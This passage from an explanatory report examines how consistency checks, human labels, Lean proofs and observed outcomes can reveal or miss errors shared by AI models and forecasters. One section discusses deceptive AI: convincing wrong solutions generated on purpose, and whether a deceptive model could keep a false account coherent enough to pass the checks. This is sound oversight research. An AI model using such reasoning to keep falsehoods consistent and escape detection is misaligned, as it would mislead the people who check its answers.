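Gorbett and colleagues give an example with 100 pairs. Two models both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of these they also both accept the true claim. False agreement is therefore 10% and the floor is 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts only the false claim, so the tester can't prove that the two models share an error.

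The guarantee depends on the pairs being valid. If both claims in a pair are true, two models that accept both are right, but the tester would count a shared error. "The film is funny" and "The film is sad" would be a poor pair because a film can be both. The pairs came from existing datasets, and only those in one dataset, about simple facts, were strict logical opposites. In practice, a tester would have to generate complements for new claims, which creates more chances for mistakes.

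### Why no one can rule out shared flips

Suppose a tester has recorded every verdict but doesn't know which claims are true. In one pair, both models accept claim A and reject claim B. They are both right if A is true, but have made a shared flip if B is true. The verdicts are the same in either case, so no calculation from them can distinguish the two.

The tester can consider this swap for each pair separately, which gives exact limits on false agreement:

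- *Lowest possible rate*: choose the true claims so that the models share as few errors as possible. Shared errors remain only in pairs where both models accept both claims, so this rate is the consistency floor.
- *Highest possible rate*: choose the true claims so that the models share as many errors as possible. Every pair in which both models accept the same claim now contains a shared error.

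Suppose that in 90 of the 100 pairs in the example, the models accept a claim in common. The verdicts then show only that false agreement is between 6% and 90%. The upper limit is nearly useless because it counts almost all agreement as possible error. More pairs would make the estimates of both limits more precise but would not bring the limits closer together.

The argument resembles Afrin and Shihab's proof that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. A tester can narrow the range only by adding labels or assumptions, and the assumptions may be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues used Dawid and Skene's method, which assumes conditional independence, to estimate a maximum for the rate of false agreement. On film reviews, the actual rate exceeded this estimate for about two-thirds of the model pairs.

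*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves two results about learning in the long run. Learning to detect false outputs from correct examples alone is as hard as identifying an unknown language from its sentences. With examples of both correct and false outputs, labelled as such, detection is always possible.

### How much shared error could be certified?

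Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They used five datasets of true and false claims, covering simple facts, common misconceptions, questions about short passages, whether one text follows from another, and whether film reviews were positive. They could build complements without labels for every dataset except the one on misconceptions.

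The researchers asked each model whether a claim was true and recorded the probability it gave to "Yes". Many models favoured "Yes" whatever the claim, so they often accepted both claims in a pair. When any probability above 50% counted as acceptance, the floor accounted for 71–98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. These figures are less impressive than they look, because two models that accepted every claim would score 100%.

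To remove this bias, the researchers adjusted each model's cut-off until the model accepted as many claims as a classifier trained on its internal activity did. The floor then accounted for 30–78% of false agreement.

They also calculated the *risk of false agreement*, which is how often a claim is false when both models accept it. With the adjusted cut-offs, the typical risk ranged from 8% to 37% on the questions about passages, the text comparisons and the film reviews. The minimum risk that could be proved from contradictions alone ranged from 2% to 11%. On simple facts, the risk was below 3%.

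In the worst of these results, over a third of the claims that two models agreed on were false, but a tester without labels could have proved only that about a tenth were. The models answered without writing out any reasoning, so the exact rates may not hold for models that reason before they answer.

### Reading the models' internal activity

Two models might give the same wrong answer but represent the claim differently inside. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by training probes to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true, then measuring false agreement between two models' probes. The table gives the results for one type of probe, with each output's cut-off set so that it accepts as many claims as the probe does.

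| | Models' outputs | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Rate expected if errors were independent | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Extra from correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Correlation between errors | 0.25 | 0.28 |

False agreement fell by about a third, almost entirely because the probes were more accurate than the outputs. The probes' errors were no more independent than the outputs' errors. A second type of probe reduced false agreement by a similar amount, from 14.5% to 8.8%, but its errors were clearly more correlated than the outputs' errors.

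The comparison favours the probes because the researchers trained only the probes for the task, using labelled claims. The probes halved false agreement on common misconceptions but made no clear difference on simple facts. Averaged over all five datasets, disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors.

Using models from different families had little effect either. False agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them with the first type of probe, and 8.4% and 8.9% with the second. Errors were less correlated between families, but the reduction was too small to matter much when individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

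Choosing the least correlated pair could even be harmful. On simple facts, that pair had a false agreement rate of 4.9%, while the best pair had 0.6%. On the questions about passages, the figures were 12.8% and 6.3%. The least correlated pairs contained less accurate probes, and their extra errors outweighed the benefit of the lower correlation.

### Why training for consistency lowers the floor

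If a model accepts exactly one claim in each pair, it never contradicts itself. Two such models could both choose the false claim in the same 10 of 100 pairs, giving a false agreement rate of 10% and a floor of 0%. If they both chose the false claim in the same 50 pairs, the floor would still be 0%.

Training can produce this pattern because a model can stop contradicting itself in two ways. Suppose the correct answer is "smaller" and the model used to accept both "smaller" and "larger". It can learn to reject "larger", which corrects the error, or to reject "smaller", which turns the contradiction into a flip. Both changes lower the floor by the same amount, and telling them apart requires labels.

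Gorbett and colleagues saw this effect when they trained some probes on both claims of each pair and others on only one. The table breaks down the false agreement for the probes trained on both claims.

| Dataset | Training | Counted by the floor | Shared flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about passages | one claim | 20% | 50% |
| Questions about passages | both claims | 5% | 73% |
| Text comparisons | one claim | 46% | 24% |
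| Text comparisons | both claims | 21% | 47% |

In the remaining cases, one probe accepted both claims and the other accepted only the false one. Training on both claims made little difference for this type of probe on film reviews or simple facts. For the second type, it reduced the share counted in the floor on all four datasets.

A low floor is therefore weak evidence that two models share few errors, especially if their developers trained them to be consistent. The floor is more useful for deciding whether to filter out contradictions, because it shows how much false agreement a tester could remove just by rejecting pairs in which both models accept both claims.

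### Finding suspicious claims

The floor also doesn't identify which of the other accepted claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues therefore trained a *false-agreement detector* on labelled examples of shared errors. It uses the internal activity of both models to rank the claims that both probes accepted. This is consistent with the proof because the detector uses labels and gives a ranking rather than a guarantee.

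When trained and tested on the same dataset, the detector averaged an AUROC of 0.82 with the first type of probe (guessing would score 0.5). On simple facts, reviewing the most suspicious 10% of the accepted claims would have found 78% of the false ones.

On datasets outside the detector's training data, the average fell to between 0.64 and 0.66, depending on the type of probe. On simple facts, the same amount of review would have found only 38% of the false claims. With the first type of probe, the detector did worse than chance in 67 of 428 combinations of model pair and dataset. In those cases, reviewing its top-ranked claims could find fewer false claims than reviewing the same number at random.

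A detector that read only the better model's activity did slightly better than one that read both models' activity, and probes trained only to tell true claims from false ones reached 0.90. These results suggest that the two-model detector was picking up signs of error within each model rather than a distinct sign that both were making the same mistake.

A simpler score ranks each claim by the confidence of the less confident probe. It needs no labelled examples of shared errors, although the probes need labels for training. It reached 0.77 with the second type of probe, better than the detector's 0.73, and 0.71 with the first. It did better with both types than a detector trained on other datasets, so confidence works better when a tester has no labels for the new claims. But it helps least with errors that both probes make confidently, because it ranks them among the least suspicious claims.

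## What do consistency checks show about a model better than its examiners?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers had the correct answers and could count the errors that consistency checks missed. If a model is better at a task than any person, people may be unable to supply those answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes testing such models against relations that people can still verify. An amateur can't tell whether a chess engine is right to give White a 70% chance of winning, but knows that Black should get the same 70% if the two sides swap positions and the turn to move.

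### Chess, forecasting and bail

The researchers first tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than people. It scores each position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win). They used four relations:

- *Board transformation*: with no pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the score.
- *Recommended move*: playing the engine's own best move should leave the expected result about the same.
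- *Forced move*: if a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the expected result.
- *Position mirroring*: giving each player the other's position should not change the score.

| Relation | Positions tested | Scores differ by more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
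| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large violations were rare but could be serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions reduced violations by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that evolved positions to provoke violations found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did, so a low violation rate on random positions is weak evidence about the worst cases.

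The second task was forecasting events years away. The table shows how often two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, violated each relation by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Relation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event does and doesn't happen add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Some quantities only move one way, such as the 100-metre world record | 42.0% | 16.0% |
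| *P*(A given B) × *P*(B) = *P*(B given A) × *P*(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

In the third task, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then decided again after the researchers made each criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), it switched from denying bail to granting it when the record got worse. The low rate is not evidence of good judgement, because each case contained only a few details and the model could apply a simple rule to all of them.

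Fluri and colleagues conclude that failing a consistency check shows a model can't be trusted to be right in high-stakes decisions, but they warn against absolute trust in future models that pass simple checks.

Newer models pass many simple checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it tested did very well on two of them, one of which requires a model to rate Bitcoin no more likely to exceed $220,000 than $200,000. But inconsistencies remain when a model answers related questions separately. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a forecaster that combined GPT-5.1 with news searches. Its average squared error on negation was 0.047, the same as if its probabilities for an event and its opposite always added up to about 122% or 78% instead of 100%.

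### Betting against a forecaster

Forecasting can directly test whether consistency tracks correctness, because the outcomes eventually become known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured inconsistency by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election. For 60 cents each, a gambler could sell the forecaster two bets, one on each candidate, that pay $1 if that candidate wins. The gambler would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. Such a set of bets is called a *Dutch book*. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the forecasts don't fit any probability distribution.

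Paleka and colleagues used a betting rule that penalises inconsistencies more heavily near 0 and 1. If the forecaster gives an event probability *p* and its opposite probability *q*, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

The measure is about 0.010 for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, and about 0.057 for forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, although both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.1. Because the measure has the same unit for every relation, the researchers could combine the results of ten checks.

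They then compared inconsistency with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, so a positive correlation means more consistent forecasters were more accurate. The forecasters used models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview.

| Correlation with the Brier score | Questions from prediction markets | Questions from news articles |
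|---|---|---|
| *P*(A) × *P*(B given A) = *P*(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Limits on *P*(A or B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, for comparison | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The combined checks predicted accuracy only slightly better than a general knowledge test did. The researchers acknowledge that part of the correlation may exist because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

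A forecaster can also pass some checks easily without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that one who always answers 50% satisfies three of the ten checks, but their definitions imply that it satisfies seven. The three it fails had the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions. This fits the earlier result for Weka's classifier, where the most effective relation was the one that a constant answer could not satisfy.

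Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found a stronger correlation in a narrower test. Fifteen models estimated the chances of 14 events concerning a stock's return on the next day, such as a rise within its normal range. The researchers then calculated the largest profit per dollar staked that someone could guarantee by betting against each model's estimates. It ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Ranking the models by this profit gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a correlation of 0.91. However, the models differed a hundredfold in consistency but only slightly in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes in training.

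Andrews and Sarkar stress that a forecaster can be coherent without being accurate. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent, whatever events the tester asks about.

### Does making forecasts consistent improve them?

A correlation between models doesn't show that making one model more consistent will make it more accurate. For simple corrections there is a guaranteed gain, but it is small. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. Subtracting half the excess from each gives 0.45 and 0.55:

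- If the event happens, the total squared error falls from 0.61 to 0.605.
- If it doesn't, the total falls from 0.41 to 0.405.

The gain is (*p* + *q* − 1)²/2 in both cases, but it applies to the pair of forecasts, not to each one. If the event happens, lowering its probability from 0.5 to 0.45 makes that forecast worse.

Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrected GPT-4o-mini's answers by a similar method. The corrected answers were more consistent on the relations used for the correction, but not reliably on others, and they were not reliably more accurate. Fluri and colleagues had seen a similar problem with prompting. When they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, its negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its violations from rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

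Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of correcting the GPT-5.1 forecaster on 1,587 questions with known outcomes. The violations in the table concern sets of outcomes whose probabilities should add up to 1.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model with no special training | +4.0% | −100% |
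| Average ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Language model trained to reconcile forecasts | −9.3% | −86% |

Two methods removed every violation, but one improved accuracy and the other reduced it. The most accurate method left some violations. It used the reasoning behind each related forecast, and without that reasoning its improvement fell to 2.7%. Its training also used the outcomes of earlier questions, so it learned from more than consistency.

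Training for better forecasts doesn't fix every inconsistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model to forecast. Overall violations fell by 15% on the betting measure, but the model became less consistent on negation.

Results on factual claims are similar. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), forcing a model's probabilities to be consistent raised accuracy from 53% to 61% on claims paired with their negations, but lowered it from 50% to 47% on pairs of paraphrases. A model trained to avoid guaranteed losses was slightly more accurate on facts than a control, at 84.8% compared with 83.2%.

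### Contrast-consistent search

Some researchers hoped to use consistency to find out what a model knows even when its answers are wrong. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced *contrast-consistent search*, which looks for a direction in a model's internal activity that separates true claims from false ones. It uses no labels to find that direction:

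1. Turn each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's internal activity for each text. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" texts or all the "No" texts, so that the last word itself matters less.
3. Train a probe that gives the "Yes" text a probability *p*⁺ of being true and the "No" text a probability *p*⁻. Choose the probe that makes the following *loss* as small as possible, averaged over all questions:

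[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The paper argued that truth has this consistent structure and that few other features in a language model are likely to share it.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the loss cannot distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no feature of the questions. If *h* is such a feature, equal to 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, a probe can output *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. Both terms of the loss are then zero, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0. The table shows a probe that detects only whether a question mentions cats.

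| Question | *p*⁺ ("Yes") | *p*⁻ ("No") | Loss | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Can cats fly? | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Is Paris in France? | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |

A second theorem shows that, with a slightly corrected loss, any probe can be changed to give any set of answers without changing its loss. These proofs show that such probes exist, but whether training will find them depends on which features are most prominent in the model's activity.

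The researchers therefore tested what training finds in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews with either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

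In a more realistic test, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. In another test, the examples showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the probes predicted wrong answers about companies, though they did well on other topics.

These results don't prove that the model represented Alice's beliefs. The researchers note that the probe for her explicit opinions may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt. But either feature would satisfy the consistency condition without being the truth.

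### Eliciting answers by maximising coherence

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used a stronger condition than negation. Their method, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), searches for a set of labels that support one another. It scores a set of labels as

α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions),

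where a pretrained model supplies the probabilities and α sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts with a few random labels, often eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most likely given the rest, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves, and occasionally even if it doesn't.

Models trained on these labels did almost as well as models trained on correct labels. They scored 77.0%, compared with 78.1%, on judging solutions to maths problems, and 90.9%, compared with 92.0%, on common misconceptions.

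In another task, the model had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. People's labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate, so their consistency was almost no evidence that they were right. ICM's labels were about 80% accurate.

The penalty for contradictions contributed little to some of the results. It mainly stopped ICM from giving every example the same label. Most of ICM's success came from the first term, and therefore from what the model had already learned. When the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connected the sun with quality.

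Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, looked for failures on harder data. They tested contrast-consistent search and a cheaper relative of ICM, among other methods, on Llama models:

- When prompts for maths problems included a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points.
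- When asked whether politicians' statements were true, nearly all the methods gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.
- On a mixture of maths solutions and political opinions, the methods were about as confident about the opinions, which have no correct answer, as about the maths.

Combining several probes helped with some of these problems but did not reliably solve them. The researchers warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, when there are no correct answers to compare against.

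### Does coherent falsehood become harder to sustain?

The argument for checking coherence is that a falsehood has to fit with everything else a model outputs. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) that a deceptive answer must avoid true statements that would expose it. It may look plausible alone but improbable beside answers to related questions. They also argue that pretraining limits which falsehoods can be coherent, since most conflict with the text the model learned from.

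In a preliminary experiment, GPT-5 was asked to write honest solutions to sets of about five related maths problems, and also solutions that were wrong but convincing. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it judged them directly, but a score based on how well the solutions in a set predicted one another favoured the honest ones. This is encouraging because the small model could not have marked the solutions itself. However, the prompt did not ask for errors that were consistent with one another, so the experiment did not test a determined attempt at coherent deception.

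Improving coherence can also help a model that isn't deceptive. Over 40 rounds, a small Llama model's accuracy on school maths rose from 25% to 36%. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 46%, but identifying that round requires knowing the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues warn that pushing coherence too far can reduce accuracy, particularly on topics on which the model has had little training.

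On the opposing view, some falsehoods are already coherent. Farquhar and colleagues expect models to represent what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, because doing so helps predict text. Such beliefs can satisfy the same relations as knowledge, so adding relations might rule out "Banana" and "Shed" without ruling out the beliefs of a particular group or person.

Later evidence supports this. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used ICM to find the views of particular countries and political groups. Given ICM's labels as examples, a model predicted the majority answer in different countries 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples came from real survey answers. This shows that maximising coherence can recover opinions as well as facts. The prompts named the group, however, so the result isn't evidence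 that a model would choose someone else's viewpoint unasked.

Whether more relations help depends on what kind they are. Suppose a model labels three claims about a football team as true or false: it won the World Cup, it reached the final, and it got through the group stage. There are eight possible sets of labels. A team that won must have reached the final, and a team that reached the final must have got through the group stage, which leaves four sets:

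| Won | Reached the final | Got through the group stage |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |
| false | false | false |

Each row describes a way the tournament could have gone, so only a fact about the tournament can rule one out, not another rule of logic. Knowing that the team won settles all three claims, while knowing only that it got through the group stage leaves three rows. Adding logical relations therefore makes a false account harder to keep consistent, but not impossible, just as every sine identity still allowed some wrong functions.

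Qiu and colleagues say that coherence works because pretraining teaches the model facts, but they leave open whether those facts are enough to identify the truth. Pretraining also teaches the model common mistakes, and a mistake that most people make may fit the training text better than the correct answer.

The evidence that consistency checks work is therefore strongest for ordinary errors, which a model has no need to keep consistent. It is much weaker for a model that reports what people would believe. None of these experiments trained a model to maintain a false account across many relations, so nobody knows how quickly that becomes difficult. People can also check only the relations they know about. A model that reported their beliefs back to them would fail these checks only if it misreported those beliefs or if the beliefs contradicted each other.

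## What evidence can expose an error that consistency checks miss?

Evidence from outside the compared systems, called an *anchor*, can expose an error that fits every metamorphic relation and appears in every system. An anchor can be a label from a trusted source, a computer-checked proof, or an observed outcome. Each kind covers only some questions and can itself be wrong.

### How many labels does an audit need?

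The simplest evidence is a random sample of answers that people have marked right or wrong. Marking catches an error that several systems share as easily as any other, because the marker compares each answer with the truth rather than with another system's answer.

If a system's error rate is ε, the chance that *n* randomly chosen answers contain no error is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the tester wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. The sample must be large enough that a system with a 1% error rate would get through it without an error no more than 5% of the time:

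0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

A sample of 299 answers with no errors is therefore enough. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same figure for tests for harmful outputs. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the general formula, which produces the other figures in this table.

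| Error rate to rule out | Answers needed, all correct |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If the tester decides in advance to allow one error, ruling out an error rate of 1% takes 473 answers. A good system can also fail the audit, since one with an error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of giving 299 answers without an error.

The result applies only to questions from the same source in the same proportions. Suppose a tenth of the questions are hard, and the system gets 9% of those wrong and all the easy ones right. Its overall error rate is 0.9%, but if users later ask hard questions half the time, the rate rises to 4.5%. A sample of 299 would contain about 30 hard questions, and even 30 correct answers would show only that the error rate on hard questions is probably below 10%.

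To learn more about hard questions, the tester has to sample them separately, which works only if someone can mark the answers. Repeating one task doesn't help either. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that one of OpenAI's published results came from repeated attempts at a single task, which can't replace independent trials.

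A comparison of two models works well with an audit in which people grade every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements. If 299 randomly chosen agreements contain no error, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the agreements are wrong, however much the models' errors overlap. Human labels can also train tools such as the false-agreement detector or the cross-model probe, but those only rank answers by how suspicious they look.

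### Combining a few labels with many unlabelled answers

Marking is expensive, while a model can judge thousands of answers cheaply. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the two. As *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes it, the method assumes that the judge may be biased, estimates the bias from a small sample that people have labelled, and corrects for it. For example:

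1. A judge accepts 90% of 10,000 answers.
2. People mark another 200 answers, also chosen at random, and find 170 correct (85%). The judge accepts 182 of the 200 (91%), so it overrates the system by 6 percentage points.
3. The corrected estimate is 90% − 6% = 84%.

If the judge was wrong about 16 of the 200 answers, this estimate has a standard error of 2.0 points, compared with 2.5 for the 200 labels alone. The gain is modest, but the method doesn't require the judge's errors to be independent of the system's, because the labelled sample measures how often the judge accepts the system's mistakes.

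A judge whose scores are on the wrong scale can make an estimate much worse than one from the labels alone. In a test on human preferences with 100 labels, *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports an average squared error of 0.0014 for the labels alone and 0.495 for the basic method, which also uses the judge's scores. Adjusting those scores to fit the labels reduced the error to 0.0014.

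Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, combine the scores of several classifiers to estimate how accurate each one is. Their method first models how the classifiers score items in each true category. The unlabelled items show how the scores cluster, and the labelled ones show which cluster belongs to which category. The method then calculates the probability of each label for every unlabelled item and estimates accuracy from these probabilities.

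With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled items, the estimates were within 1.5 percentage points of the true accuracy on average, compared with 3.4 for the next best method. The five tasks included detecting toxic comments and predicting hospital admissions. The error was 5.6 times smaller than with labels alone when there were 20 labels, but only 1.6 times smaller when there were 100. On one task, predicting which molecules inhibit a coronavirus, using the 100 labels alone was slightly more accurate.

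Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, this one doesn't assume that the classifiers make independent errors. But it can miss errors they all share. Suppose every classifier confidently misclassifies the same 2% of items. The scores for these items look like the scores for correctly classified items, and a random sample of 20 labelled items has a 67% chance of including none of them. The method would then probably count these errors as correct answers. It also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same distribution.

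### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Labels can show how often a system is wrong, but not whether a particular new answer is right. In mathematics, a proof can establish that. A *proof assistant* such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof against fixed logical rules, so the result doesn't depend on how many models or people find the argument convincing.

OpenAI used Lean to check its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down after a smooth start. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), AI agents took about 88 hours to find a proof that the equations can break down, and translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

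The check shows that the formal statement follows from the definitions and the rules of logic, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the accompanying code, also gives its main theorem in words: for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time.

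The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questioned whether a breakdown under an outside force meets the prize's criteria. Reading the official problem can settle this question, which Lean can't check. The problem lists four alternatives, and OpenAI proved statement C, which concerns a breakdown with such a force.

An earlier attempt to state the same problem in Lean went wrong twice. In *Formalization of the Millennium Prize Problems*, Joseph (2025) published a version in which the question was whether one given set of starting conditions led to a smooth solution or a breakdown. Within two hours, another Lean user pointed out that the real question is whether all starting conditions give smooth solutions or some do not.

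Joseph then proposed a statement that joined these two possibilities with "or". One of them must be true, so anyone could have proved the statement without learning anything about fluids. Lean would have correctly accepted the proof, just as it would accept a proof that sin(5*x*) satisfies the five sine relations.

*Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) describes tools that compare a finished proof with a separate copy of the target statement, but someone trustworthy has to write that copy. People can now have AI write their Lean code (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026), which makes this requirement more important.

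The checker can also have bugs. A participant in the discussion that Rute started lists several, including one that affected proofs by DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system. When a search command failed, Lean sometimes marked the goal as finished without a proof and gave no warning. An extra check of what the proofs assumed would have exposed this.

### Waiting for outcomes

Most questions can't be stated formally and proved, but events sometimes reveal the answer. A forecast turns out right or wrong, or an experiment succeeds or fails, regardless of what the models predicted or their builders believed.

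Outcomes often come too late to be useful. A forecast for 2040 can't be checked until the model that made it is long obsolete, so testers use questions whose answers will be known within weeks or months. Accuracy on those questions may not carry over to distant ones. Medical researchers have the same problem with *surrogate endpoints*, early measurements such as blood pressure that stand in for later outcomes such as strokes. Kaur notes that a surrogate supports claims about the later outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the patients concerned.

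A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether a probability was right. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance to events that really have a 50% chance, about 100 independent outcomes are needed for the gap to be twice the standard error. Forecasts that depend on the same event, such as an election, provide much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts.

Selection can hide errors completely when a model's advice determines which outcomes are recorded. Suppose a model recommends bail for 600 of 1,000 suspects, and the court follows its advice. The tester learns whether those 600 return for trial, but not whether the other 400 would have. If the model was wrong about 300 of the 400, no recorded outcome would show it. Releasing some of the 400 at random could expose these errors, but a court might reject that experiment as unsafe or unfair.

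Checking predictions against outcomes can also make a poor model look good. In one task in Shanmugam and colleagues' study, classifiers predicted which emergency patients would return within 30 days. All of them were about 98% accurate, mainly because few patients returned.

### When the anchor shares the error

The people who label answers may hold the same misconceptions that models learned from human writing. Testers also sometimes use one model's answers as the reference for another.

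*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried to correct judges' preference for long answers. The correction helped when the human reference labels did not favor long answers. On a set ranked by GPT-4, however, the judge found 52% of the top two answers after the correction, down from 58%. The score may have fallen because longer answers really were better there, or because GPT-4, which rewarded detail, shared the judge's bias.

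*A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) proposes a way to measure this contamination. As in Afrin and Shihab's analysis, each judge's score is the answer's true quality plus a common error and an individual error. Each anchor's score contains the same true quality, a fraction λ of the common error (zero for a clean anchor), and its own individual error.

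With at least two judges and two anchors, the covariances between their scores determine λ. In this example, quality and the common error each have variance 1 (*V*ₜ = *V*꜀ = 1), and both anchors have λ = 0.5.

| Pair | Covariance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges (*K*) | *V*ₜ + *V*꜀ | 2 |
| A judge and an anchor (*M*₁ or *M*₂) | *V*ₜ + λ*V*꜀ | 1.5 |
| Two anchors (*P*) | *V*ₜ + λ₁λ₂*V*꜀ | 1.25 |

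The tester sees only the covariances, but can recover the variance of quality from

*V*ₜ = (*KP* − *M*₁*M*₂) / (*K* + *P* − *M*₁ − *M*₂) = (2.5 − 2.25) / (3.25 − 3) = 1.

Therefore *V*꜀ is 1 and both values of λ are 0.5. A tester who trusted the first anchor would take its covariance with the judges, 1.5, as the variance of quality. The second anchor has the same covariance with the judges, so it would look clean too.

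The method relies on a *single-common-factor assumption*: apart from quality, the judges share only one error, which affects them all equally. No test can fully confirm this, and the method fails in several cases:

- If an anchor contains the common error in full (λ = 1), the formula divides by zero. Close to that point, the estimates become erratic.
- If an error affects every judge and every anchor equally, the formula counts it as quality, and nothing in the scores reveals it.
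- If a shared prompt biases all the judges but not the anchors, the contamination can look too low. In one simulation, the estimate fell from 0.70 to 0.57.
- If all the scores are ratings with a few steps, such as 1 to 5, no number of anchors is enough.

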